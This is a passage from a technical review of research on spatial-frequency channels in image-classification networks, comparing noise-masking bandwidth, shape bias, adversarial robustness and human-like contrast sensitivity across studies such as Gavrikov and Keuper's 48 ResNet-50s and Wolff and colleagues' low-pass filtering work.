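This is about 39 for a budget of 0.1 and 6.1 for a budget of 4/255. Even the smaller attack can exceed the strongest training budget, 5, and can be about 600 times larger than the weakest, 0.01. Training against perturbations of 0.01 would probably not protect a network from it. Whatever the explanation, the link between a wide channel and robustness appeared under one unusually strong attack but not under the standard one.

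### The proposal to narrow the channel

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to make a network more robust should look for ways to narrow its channel. Their strongest result on robustness conflicts with this advice, because the adversarially trained networks became more robust as their channels widened.

They regard adversarial training as a flawed way to make networks robust. It protects a network from one kind of attack but widens its channel, which exposes it to noise at frequencies that people can ignore. They consider such noise another kind of attack. People have a narrow channel and resist both adversarial perturbations and noise outside that channel. Narrower channels went with more shape bias across all the networks, and with more robustness among those without adversarial training. Subramanian and colleagues returned to the idea in 2026, suggesting that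 the human visual system gives up useful information by using only a narrow band of frequencies and gains robustness in exchange.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who chooses the noise. Consider a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from several frequency bands, giving band $i$ a weight $w_i$. Let $d_i$ be how strongly the picture favours the correct answer in that band. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer has an $L_2$ length of

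$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

This is largest when each weight is proportional to $d_i$, where it equals $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$. If four bands each have $d_i = 3$, a classifier that uses all four has $r = \sqrt{36} = 6$, while one that uses a single band has $r = 3$. Noise in the other three bands doesn't affect the single-band classifier, but an attacker who knows its weights will put the whole perturbation into the band it uses, and will need a perturbation only half as large as for the four-band classifier.

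In this simple model, a narrow channel protects against noise outside it but makes a white-box attack easier. The best defence in the model is to spread the weights over all the bands that have useful evidence, which suggests why adversarial training might widen a channel. Real networks are not linear, so the calculation isn't conclusive. The human channel could also be a side effect of whatever makes people robust.

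Subramanian and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to find out whether the relationship is causal. Shao, Ren and colleagues later reported in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026) that networks aligned with brain activity develop a bias towards the human channel, but that this bias does not explain their robustness.

### VOneNet

Subramanian and colleagues support their proposal by citing VOneNet, a convolutional network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and showed that it resisted perturbations better than ordinary networks.

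*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the first stage, called the VOneBlock, which doesn't learn from data. It begins with a set of Gabor filters, each of which responds to a small patch of stripes at one orientation and spatial frequency. The filters' orientations, frequencies and sizes are drawn at random from the distributions that physiologists have recorded in real brain cells. Half of the 512 output channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when the light and dark stripes fall in the right places. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to the stripes wherever they fall within the patch. The block then adds random variation like that of real cells, whose responses differ each time they receive the same input.

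In a VOneNet based on a ResNet, the block replaces the network's first stage, and a small trainable layer reduces the block's 512 outputs to the 64 that the next stage takes as input (*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, 2023). The remaining layers are trained as usual.

VOneNet's V1-like filters did not give it a narrow, human-like channel. In the 2023 experiment, the VOneNet version of ResNet-50 had a channel 4.2 octaves wide ($\sigma = 1.79$), compared with 3.98 for ResNet-50. The difference is too small to matter, but VOneNet clearly didn't get its robustness from a narrower channel. Its channel was centred at 27 cycles per image, further from the human 39.6 than ResNet-50's 39.3, and its peak noise sensitivity was 1.22, compared with 0.71 for ResNet-50.

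Narrow filters need not produce a narrow channel, because the block contains hundreds of filters tuned to many frequencies, much like the parallel filters that Campbell and Robson proposed, and the later layers can learn to use any of them. This also complicates the 2026 suggestion that the early visual cortex sets the width of the human channel. For that to be true, something must also restrict which of the early filters the later areas use.

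The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports a more direct test, which narrowed what VOneNet's first stage passes by removing the Gabor filters with the highest frequencies. This made the network more robust to blurred pictures but less robust to white-box attacks, which the proposal was meant to address.

VOneNet's resemblance to the brain may not be necessary for its robustness either. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the biological first stage with wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters, and added simple Gaussian noise. This network was much more robust than the models built from primate data. The random variation inside VOneNet may contribute as much to its robustness as its filters do.

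### Newer models

The networks in the 2023 experiment came out in 2022 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a channel width for any vision model released in 2025 or 2026. Peiris and colleagues ran their 2026 test on one network from each architecture in the PyTorch library, such as a ResNet and a VGG, so it does not cover those newer models either.

In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) gave the frequency-noise test to a range of more recent models and found that many outperformed people. They attribute this to larger models, larger collections of training pictures and training on images together with text. They report performance in noise but not bandwidths, and a model that tolerates more noise than people at every frequency could have either a wide or a narrow channel.

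*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) used masking on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers hid small patches of stripes behind gratings or noise, so the experiments were about detecting simple patterns, as in Campbell and Robson's work, rather than recognizing objects.

Subramanian and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that recent foundation models may differ from the older networks, since training on images and text has made them more robust to noise. They did not test any of these models, but they suspect that the models become robust by suppressing the noise almost entirely, whereas the human brain still responds to noise while recognising the object.

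## A repeat of the test on 48 versions of one network

The 76 networks in the 2023 experiment differed in architecture, training method and training pictures, and any of these could have produced the correlations. In 2024, Gavrikov and his colleague Janis Keuper measured channels in 48 networks with the same architecture. Networks with narrower channels did better on ordinary and damaged photographs, but those with wider channels had more shape bias and resisted adversarial perturbations better.

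Differences in architecture alone can create a correlation between channel width and shape bias. Suppose every vision transformer has a channel 3.5 octaves wide and a shape bias of 0.5, and every convolutional network has a channel 4.5 octaves wide and a shape bias of 0.2. Across all the networks, narrower channels would go with stronger shape bias, yet narrowing the channel of any one network might not change its shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore used only ResNet-50s with the same activation function, and excluded networks that had trained on images from outside ImageNet.

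One of the 48 networks had the original ResNet-50 training. Fifteen came from a series made for research on adversarial training, including one with a budget of 0, which is ordinary training. Twelve had trained on distorted or blended pictures, ten had used newer training recipes, and six had first learned from unlabeled pictures. Three had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, and the last had kept its pattern detectors at their random starting values.

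### Changes to the test

The 2023 test used about 31 photographs for each combination of noise strength and frequency band, with different photographs in each. Gavrikov and Keuper tested all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set in every combination, so no band could seem important just because it happened to get difficult ones. When accuracy is near 50%, chance typically shifts the measurement by about 9 percentage points either way with 31 photographs, and by about 0.2 with 50,000.

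They also scored answers against all 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of 16 broad ones, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another became an error. The 1,000-category test is harder, and it may depend on finer detail. Nobody has given it to people, so the channel widths it produces can't be compared with the one-octave width measured in people.

The last change was to divide each accuracy by the network's accuracy on the same faint grey photographs without noise. The threshold for a band was then the noise strength that halved the network's noise-free accuracy.

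Gavrikov and Keuper kept the 50% level, which they admit is as arbitrary as it was in the original. They evidently kept the whole-number thresholds too, because the 48 networks have only 20 different sets of fitted values, and 13 networks share one set. Using 50,000 photographs makes each accuracy precise, but the noise strength still doubles from one step to the next.

### The baseline-accuracy objection

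Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for the 50% rule's tendency to make a weak network's channel look too wide.

Suppose network A has 90% accuracy on clean photographs, network B has 56%, and noise reduces both by the same proportion. At 28 cycles per image, a noise strength of 0.01 leaves either network with 93% of its clean accuracy, 0.02 leaves 85%, 0.04 leaves 65%, 0.08 leaves 40% and 0.16 leaves 15%. For each octave away from 28 cycles per image, the noise strength must double to have the same effect.

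At 28 cycles per image, A falls below 50% correct when the noise reaches 0.08, since 40% of 90 is 36. B does so at 0.02, since 85% of 56 is 47.6. Scoring every band from 0 to 4, as in 2023, gives:

| | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 | Width at half height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, 50% correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 octaves |
| Network B, 50% correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 octaves |
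| Either network, half of clean accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 octaves |

The two networks rely on the same frequencies, but the 50% rule makes B's channel twice as wide as A's. Dividing by clean accuracy removes the difference.

The objection matters most for adversarially trained networks, because they do badly on faint pictures. In Gavrikov's 2023 study of adversarial training, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 84% right on a low-contrast test, while one trained against $L_2$ perturbations got 32%. On normal ImageNet photographs the gap was much smaller, 76% versus 63%.

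Subramanian and colleagues had tried the same remedy and got humped curves even for networks that had failed their entry condition. They left it out of their main analysis because it makes networks hard to compare. They also argued that a good model of human vision should exceed 50% accuracy on pictures that people classify with well over 80% accuracy.

Bandwidth is supposed to describe which frequencies a network relies on, and the scaled threshold is better for that purpose. The New York University group adopted it themselves in their 2026 analysis. Their concern about comparing networks is sound if the question is how much noise a network can tolerate, because scaling hides the fact that network A classifies better at every noise strength.

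### When the fit breaks down

Gavrikov and Keuper also fitted the 1,000-category results without scaling. For 27 of the 48 networks, the program returned a bandwidth of 11,295 octaves and a centre frequency of 3,682 cycles per image. The images can hold at most 112 cycles.

These numbers come from fitting a Gaussian curve to flat data. If a network falls below 50% at the weakest noise in every band, or is below 50% without any noise, all seven thresholds score 4. A wide enough Gaussian is nearly flat, and with the fitted values the curve stays within about 0.00001 of 4 across the seven bands. Because the program can only fit a Gaussian, it records "every band is critical" as a very wide curve.

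The ordinary ResNet-50 and all 15 networks in the adversarial series were among the 27. Of these 16, the 2023 test had produced usable fits for only the ordinary ResNet-50 and the six adversarial networks with the smallest $L_2$ budgets, so the breakdown for those seven probably comes from the switch to 1,000 categories. Scaling also changed the measured widths of networks that the unscaled method could fit. For nine of the ten networks with newer training recipes, the width fell from 5.67 octaves to between 3.71 and 4.33.

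### Adversarial training still widens the channel

The 2023 list had fits for only six of the ten strengths of $L_2$ adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper's supplement has all ten:

| Training budget | Bandwidth, 2023 (octaves) | Bandwidth, 2024 (octaves) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.45 | 5.67 | 0.21 | 75.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 5.67 | 0.22 | 75.7% | 30.6% |
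| 0.03 | 3.91 | 5.67 | 0.24 | 75.8% | 40.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 0.24 | 75.6% | 46.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.87 | 6.45 | 0.28 | 74.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 7.86 | 0.34 | 74.1% | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | – | 7.86 | 0.41 | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| 1 | – | 7.86 | 0.48 | 70.4% | 64.4% |
| 3 | – | 7.47 | 0.65 | 62.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | – | 7.92 | 0.69 | 56.1% | 53.6% |

The channel still widens after scaling, so low clean accuracy was not the whole reason for the widening found in 2023. Subramanian and colleagues were right that adversarial training broadens the range of noise frequencies that harm a network.

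The exact widths at the bottom of the table mean little, because the experimenters tested only seven one-octave bands, and a channel 7.86 octaves wide is wider than that whole range. Ten of the 15 networks in the adversarial series have channels wider than seven octaves. The widest, at 10.46 octaves, has a fitted centre just beyond the finest detail the pictures can hold.

The table also suggests that the wider channel does not cause these networks' robustness. Between budgets of 0 and 0.03, accuracy under attack more than doubles while the measured width stays the same. Between 0.25 and 1, the width again stays the same while shape bias rises from 0.34 to 0.48. The measurement could miss changes in width that are smaller than the steps between noise strengths, but if width caused either increase, it should have changed too.

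Gavrikov and Keuper used a weak attack, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5/255, about a fiftieth of the one used in 2023. They chose it because networks without adversarial training fail under anything stronger. Under this attack, those networks scored between 12% and 51%, a wide enough range to compare them.

### What the channel predicts

Gavrikov and Keuper measured how well each network generalised in four ways. The first was its average accuracy on three versions of the ImageNet test, which use ordinary photographs. The second was its accuracy on damaged or difficult photographs, from two collections with 29 kinds of artificial damage between them and a set of natural photographs that ImageNet networks tend to get wrong. The third was its accuracy on sketches, cartoons, paintings and other renditions, and the fourth was its accuracy under attack.

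They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the networks on two measures. The value is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Gavrikov and Keuper's conference poster gives the values for all 48 networks, with a dash here where the correlation was not statistically significant:

| | Ordinary | Damaged or difficult | Renditions | Under attack |
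|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Centre frequency | – | – | – | – |
| Peak noise sensitivity | 0.30 | – | – | −0.43 |
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |

Networks with narrower channels did better on ordinary and damaged photographs. This held both for the adversarial series and for the other 33 networks, although it was weaker in the second group, at −0.57 and −0.54. Networks with wider channels did better under attack. (One sentence in the paper calls this last correlation negative, but the paper's own summary, the table of results and the poster all have it the other way round.)

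The proposal to narrow the channel relied on a different result, that networks without adversarial training were more robust when their channels were narrower. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between bandwidth and accuracy under attack among these networks. A network trained on noisy pictures had one of the widest channels among the 33, at 6.35 octaves, and got 48% right under attack. The network with the narrowest channel, 3.71 octaves, got 36%, and one trained only on repainted photographs, with a 4.42-octave channel, got 12%.

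The link between narrow channels and accuracy on damaged photographs is harder to dismiss, but it may be partly a result of how the two things are measured. Several of the 29 kinds of damage are random noise, so a network that tolerates noise will do well on them. On the whole-number scale, a network that tolerates noise better at every frequency also measures as having a narrower channel, and scaling by clean accuracy doesn't prevent this. The correlation could therefore mean only that networks that resist one kind of noise also resist others.

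Centre frequency predicted nothing, even within the adversarial series. In 2023 it had varied by about an octave and helped to explain shape bias.

Peak noise sensitivity was exactly 1.00 for 34 of the 48 networks and never higher, whereas some 2023 fits had reached 1.39. A value of 1 corresponds to the weakest noise in the experiment. Many of the harder test's thresholds were probably at that limit, and the fitting program may not have let the curve go above it. Gavrikov and Keuper took so many values at exactly 1.00 as a sign of a fault in the test, so the few correlations in that row deserve little trust.

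Some of the smaller correlations may be due to chance. There are 72 correlations, covering six properties, four measures of generalisation and three groups of networks. At the significance level of 0.05 that Gavrikov and Keuper used, three or four would be expected to pass even if none of the properties were related to generalisation. Those around 0.3 are the most likely to be due to chance, because they only just pass with 48 networks.

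### Shape bias goes the other way

In 2023, networks with narrower channels followed shape more often. Across the 48 ResNet-50s, the correlation between bandwidth and shape bias was 0.62, so the networks with wider channels followed shape more often:

| Network | Bandwidth (octaves) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Newer training recipe (timm A1H) | 3.71 | 0.17 |
| Trained only on repainted photographs | 4.42 | 0.81 |
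| Original training | 5.67 | 0.21 |
| Strongest $L_2$ adversarial training | 7.92 | 0.69 |

The ten networks with newer recipes were the most accurate of the 48. They had some of the narrowest channels, and none had a shape bias above 0.21. Adversarial training increased both channel width and shape bias. These two groups of networks produce most of the correlation. Among the 33 networks outside the adversarial series, the five with the most shape bias had channel widths from 4.33 to 6.35 octaves, three below the group's median of 4.74 and two above it.

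The reversal makes sense if the 2023 trend came from the vision transformers and very large convolutional networks, which Gavrikov and Keuper excluded. Those networks had both narrow channels and a preference for shape, but a narrow channel was evidently not enough to produce that preference in a ResNet-50.

The 0.62 may be inflated, because the cue-conflict test might overstate how much adversarial training changes a network's preferences. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compared 32 ResNet-50s on cue-conflict images and on a new set designed to separate shape from texture more cleanly. On cue-conflict images, adversarial training raised the preference for shape more than methods designed to raise it. On the new images, it made no significant difference. If the new test is more accurate, the adversarially trained networks have wide channels but no unusual preference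 for shape, which removes much of the support for the correlation. Subramanian and colleagues used the same cue-conflict images, so a fault in them would also affect the 2023 trend.

### The original procedure on the same networks

Gavrikov and Keuper also ran the 2023 test, with its 16 categories and small samples, on their 48 networks. They found no reasonable correlation between any channel property and any measure of generalisation, except within the adversarial series. When they scaled the accuracies, centre frequency showed some correlation with accuracy on ordinary and damaged photographs, but this would disappear without a tail of adversarially trained networks.

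The widths from the 16-category test did not correlate with those from the 1,000-category test either, even after Gavrikov and Keuper removed every fit wider than 100 octaves. One possible reason is that about 30 photographs per condition give mostly chance results. Another is that telling a dog from a truck and telling one breed of dog from another depend on different frequencies. The rerun changed both the number of photographs and the number of categories, so it can't distinguish between these reasons. Running the 16-category test with thousands of photographs per condition would distinguish between them.

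The published 2023 and 2024 widths agree better within the adversarial series, where both rise clearly at budgets of 0.1 and 0.25. The effect of strong adversarial training seems large enough to detect with a noisy test, unlike the smaller differences between other networks.

A weakness of the adversarial series, which Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge, is that its 15 networks were trained with identical settings apart from the type and size of the perturbations. As the perturbation budget grows, ordinary accuracy falls, shape bias rises and the channel widens, so nearly every pair of properties correlates strongly. For example, the correlation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy is −0.98. Because the properties all depend on the budget, such correlations would be much the same whether or not one property affected another. Testing for such an effect would require adversarially trained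 networks with more varied training.

Gavrikov and Keuper ran the same measurements on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to check a second architecture. They used networks from five research projects, all trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. They describe the results as in line with those for ResNet-50, but published them as scatter plots without correlation values. None of the five projects used adversarial training, so the check provides little evidence about adversarially trained networks, the group with the strongest trends.

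### Low and high frequencies

The other way to find out which frequencies a network uses is to test it on filtered pictures, and Gavrikov and Keuper did this for all 48 networks. To measure low-frequency bias, they removed all frequencies above a cutoff and divided the network's accuracy on the filtered pictures by its accuracy on the intact ones. They averaged this ratio over four cutoffs, at 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the available range. In a picture 224 pixels wide, these cutoffs keep gratings with up to 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles across or down. High-frequency bias is the same average for pictures with everything below each cutoff removed.

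The ordinary ResNet-50 had a low-frequency bias of 0.63, meaning it kept on average 63% of its accuracy on blurred pictures. Its high-frequency bias was 0.01. The highest high-frequency bias of any version was 0.13, for a network trained on heavily distorted pictures. Pictures with only high frequencies left are very faint unless amplified, and people would probably recognise few of them.

Adversarial training raised low-frequency bias from 0.62 to 0.78 at the largest $L_2$ budget and lowered high-frequency bias to zero. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found using hybrid photographs. Low-frequency bias was also the best predictor of accuracy under attack, at 0.73. In networks outside the adversarial series it still predicted that accuracy, at 0.53, but bandwidth did not. Adversarial perturbations on ImageNet tend to be strongest at high frequencies, so they do less harm to a network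 that can classify images from coarse detail.

But as low-frequency bias increased in the adversarial series, accuracy under attack rose, levelled off and then fell, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell throughout. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ordinary or damaged photographs.

Unexpectedly, networks that could classify a few pictures from fine detail alone did better on ordinary photographs, damaged ones and renditions. The gains rose steeply with this ability at first and then stopped, so a little of it seems to be enough. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the benefit may come from quirks of the photographs, such as a fine pattern that happens to go with one category, rather than from recognizing the objects better. But the benefit appeared on several quite different collections, which are unlikely to share the same quirks.

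Low-frequency bias and shape bias had a correlation of 0.66, but neither guaranteed the other. The network trained only on repainted photographs had the highest shape bias, 0.81, but its low-frequency bias was 0.56, lower than the ordinary network's 0.63.

Bandwidth correlated most strongly with high-frequency bias, at −0.79. The networks with the widest channels were the least able to recognise anything from fine detail alone. Fine noise harmed the strongly adversarially trained networks in the masking test, but they could not recognise images from fine detail alone in the filtering test. Their detectors may respond to fine noise even though they can't use the fine detail in photographs. Masking therefore measures the range of frequencies at which noise disrupts a network, which can be much wider than the range that helps it recognise images.

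## Blurring images to match human contrast sensitivity

Among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, those that classified blurred pictures well also tended to resist adversarial attacks. Blurring pictures before a network receives them forces it to rely on coarse detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that this also makes a network's mistakes more like people's. They attribute the effect to blur imitating the human contrast sensitivity function. Their explanation draws on experiments that tested networks with gratings, much as Campbell and Robson had tested themselves.

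### Grating tests on networks

In a grating experiment, a person indicates which of two displays contains stripes. A network trained to name objects has no output for this choice, so researchers have to derive the choice from its internal responses.

One way to measure a network's contrast sensitivity is to train a small classifier to compare contrasts from the network's responses. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, did this for 240 pretrained networks, using the same two-alternative task that psychophysicists give to people. The threshold is the contrast at which the classifier picks the correct image often enough.

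Measuring an autoencoder's contrast sensitivity requires no extra classifier because its output is an image. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) defines sensitivity as the contrast of a grating in the output divided by its contrast in the input. This ratio corresponds to human sensitivity only if gratings of every frequency become visible at the same output contrast. The best network matched the human function with an error of 11%, and deeper networks matched it less well.

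A third approach compares a network's responses to a pattern and to a blank image. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026) measures sensitivity as the distance between the two responses in the last layer, with every pattern at the same low contrast. This gives a sensitivity curve but doesn't measure a contrast threshold.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, used the angle between the two responses. If $F_T$ and $F_R$ are the lists of numbers that a network computes for the test image and the blank one, the difference is

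$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T \cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right).$$

$S$ is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25 and $S$ is 0.09. Cai and colleagues chose this measure partly because an added classifier could introduce its own bias.

$S$ has no set value at which a network detects a grating, so Cai and colleagues compared $S$ across gratings. If a network had human contrast sensitivity, every grating at the human threshold would produce the same $S$, and higher contrasts would produce a larger one. They took the human threshold at 20 frequencies, multiplied each by ten factors from 0.5 to 2, and calculated the rank correlation between the factor and $S$. A perfect match scores 1. They also scored the networks against human thresholds for gratings hidden in noise.

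| | Stripes on a blank field | Stripes in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images, no network | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with registers | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.76 |

DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures and OpenCLIP from pictures with captions. ColorVideoVDP is an image-quality measure based on human vision. For stripes on a blank field, the OpenCLIP model in the table has the best score of any network, and only 9 of the 43 networks did better than a comparison of the raw images. Several networks matched people closely when the stripes were in noise. Cai and colleagues suggest that networks have little chance to learn about barely visible stripes on a blank background because these are rare in photographs, while patterns that hide other patterns are common.

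The results conflict on whether networks have human-like contrast sensitivity. Akbarinia et al. and the autoencoder study found curves resembling the human curve for unlimited viewing, whereas Cai et al. found little resemblance in newer and larger models. The difference may come from the extra classifier, the networks or the scoring.

### Blur at test time

Wolff and colleagues were trying to explain the human-like mistakes of Imagen, a Google text-to-image model. When other researchers used Imagen as a classifier, its mistakes were more like people's than those of any earlier model, and they suggested that this was because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels. A picture that size can hold at most 32 cycles across its width, so shrinking removes fine detail much as blur does.

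To separate the two explanations, they blurred the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, without retraining it. This model is a vision transformer trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and it doesn't generate images. They replaced each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of its neighbours, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2.5 pixels. In another condition, they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again.

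The test was the benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues built from 17 sets of altered images. People had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and chosen one of 16 categories. Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}},$$

where $p_{obs}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose a person gets 70% right and a network 80%. By chance, both would be right on 56% of the pictures and both wrong on 6%, so $p_{exp}$ is 0.62. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is 0.13/0.38, or 0.34.

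| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Same, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Same, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Same, with a learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blur closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between the network and people, and raised the network's shape bias to the human level. It also lowered the network's accuracy by 6 percentage points, to the human level. Blurring raised error consistency and shape bias in nearly all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested. With slightly stronger blur, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8, so it is hard to attribute Imagen's preference for shape to its ability to generate pictures.

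The improvement in error consistency ($\kappa$) is harder to interpret, because a difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be. If a person gets 72% of pictures right and a network 78%, the network must be right on some pictures that the person gets wrong, so $\kappa$ can be at most 0.84, compared with 1 when accuracies are equal. If error consistency rose in proportion to this limit, matching accuracies alone would take the network from 0.28 to about 0.33, just over half of the gain from blur. This estimate is rough because the benchmark calculates $\kappa$ separately for each kind and strength of alteration and then averages. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and found that OpenCLIP models tend to agree best with people when they are about as accurate as people.

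### The learned filter

Wolff and colleagues trained a filter to find out whether one could do better than blur. The filter multiplied each grating in a picture by an adjustable gain, and the filtered picture was then given to the unchanged network. The training target was the sequence of right and wrong answers that agreed best with all the human observers. Training adjusted the gains to make the correct category more likely when the target was a right answer, and to make the network's most likely wrong category more likely when the target was a wrong answer.

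The filter had 12,544 gains, more than there were pictures to fit them. To keep it from memorising the pictures, Wolff and colleagues smoothed the gains across neighbouring frequencies and penalised large ones. The fitted filter kept mainly low frequencies and agreed with people slightly better than plain blur did.

They conclude that a low-pass filter is probably optimal, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures, so 0.38 is probably too high. The penalty may also favour low-pass filters. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so the program can set the gains there near zero with little effect on the network's answers. High-pass filters did badly in a separate test, but none of the fixed filters kept only a middle band such as 28 to 56 cycles per image.

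### The argument from 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues argue that blur works because it gives the network roughly the input that the visual cortex receives from a briefly shown picture. Contrast sensitivity depends on time as well as on spatial frequency. When a grating flickers quickly, sensitivity peaks at coarser stripes, and with fast enough flicker it no longer falls off at low spatial frequencies.

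A picture shown for 200 milliseconds is equivalent to a mixture of many flicker rates. Wolff and colleagues weighted published measurements of human sensitivity at each rate by how much that rate contributes to a 200-millisecond flash, then combined them into one curve. For pictures 3 degrees wide, the size in the benchmark, the Gaussian blur that best matched this curve had a $\sigma$ of about 2.5 pixels, which also gave the highest error consistency. Using the curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

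The agreement between two separate calculations of the blur is impressive, but it is weak evidence about fine detail. Wolff and colleagues weighted errors by the inverse square of frequency to reflect the power in natural pictures, so an error at 10 cycles per degree counts a hundredth as much as an equal error at 1 cycle per degree. In a picture 3 degrees wide, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image lies between about 9 and 19 cycles per degree, where errors count for very little.

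### The conflict with the human channel

Wolff and colleagues describe their result as in line with the 2023 proposal to narrow networks' channels. But their blur removes most of the band that the 2023 experiment found people use. In a picture $w$ pixels wide, a Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of a grating with $f$ cycles per image by

$$g(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2/w^2}.$$

With a $\sigma$ of 2.5 pixels and a width of 224, the amplitude falls to half at about 17 cycles per image. The rest of the curve is:

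| Cycles per image | 5 | 11 | 19 | 28 | 39.6 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude left | 94% | 74% | 41% | 15% | 2% | 0.04% |

The blur leaves only about a fiftieth of the amplitude at 39.6 cycles per image, the centre of the human channel reported in 2023. If people recognise objects mainly from this band, a network that receives very little of it should make different mistakes from those people make.

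The position of the human channel probably explains most of the conflict. The 2026 analysis of the same 14 people's answers put the channel's centre at about 19 cycles per image, where the blur leaves 41% of the amplitude. Accounting for the pictures' size on the retina would bring the two results closer. If the 14 people saw pictures about 6 degrees wide, the cube-root rule predicts that halving the width would lower the centre by a factor of 1.26, from 19 to 15 cycles per image, where 58% of the amplitude is left. The same correction lowers the centre of the 2023 band from 39.6 to 31 cycles per image, where only 9% is left, so size alone can't reconcile the blur with that band.

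Viewing time may also contribute, since the 14 people had no time limit and short displays favour coarse detail. But Yancy and colleagues also found a narrow band at 200 milliseconds, so a brief display evidently doesn't make people use every frequency below some cutoff. Running the masking test on the same pictures at 200 milliseconds and with unlimited time would show how far the band moves. Wolff and colleagues did not try longer displays, because people then move their eyes and make too few mistakes to compare.

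A more basic problem is that the contrast sensitivity function describes thresholds, and most detail in a photograph is well above them. Cai and colleagues point to experiments on contrast constancy, in which people adjusted one grating until its contrast appeared to match that of another with a different frequency. At low contrast, the settings followed the contrast sensitivity function, but at high contrast people matched the gratings' physical contrast almost exactly. Strong edges in a photograph therefore don't look faint just because they are fine. Filtering the whole picture by this function weakens strong and weak detail by the same proportion, which human vision doesn't seem to do. But much of the fine texture in photographs has low contrast, and the function may be a fair guide for that.

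Blur could also improve a network's agreement with people without matching human vision. A network that can't use fine texture will misclassify pictures that can be identified only by that texture, and people often get those wrong too. Its errors would then be more like people's even if it recognised the remaining pictures from coarser detail than people use.

Some of the benchmark's pictures contain random pixel noise, and a blur with a $\sigma$ of 2.5 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to about 11% of its original value. Filtering out this noise can explain only part of the gain in agreement, since Wolff and colleagues found gains across all the kinds of alteration.

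### Agreement with people and resistance to attack

Wolff and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, so their paper provides no evidence that blur protects a network against them. Li and colleagues had found some protection from blurring, but the formula for blur suggests why it would be limited. To reach the network at full strength, a perturbation at 39.6 cycles per image has to be 47 times as strong before blurring, while one at 5 cycles per image has to be only 6% stronger. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore put the perturbation into low frequencies. The protection then depends on how easily coarse perturbations fool the network, which error consistency doesn't measure.

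Higher shape bias doesn't guarantee robustness either, since the network with the most shape bias in Gavrikov and Keuper's study did badly even under a weak adversarial attack.

### Training on blurred pictures

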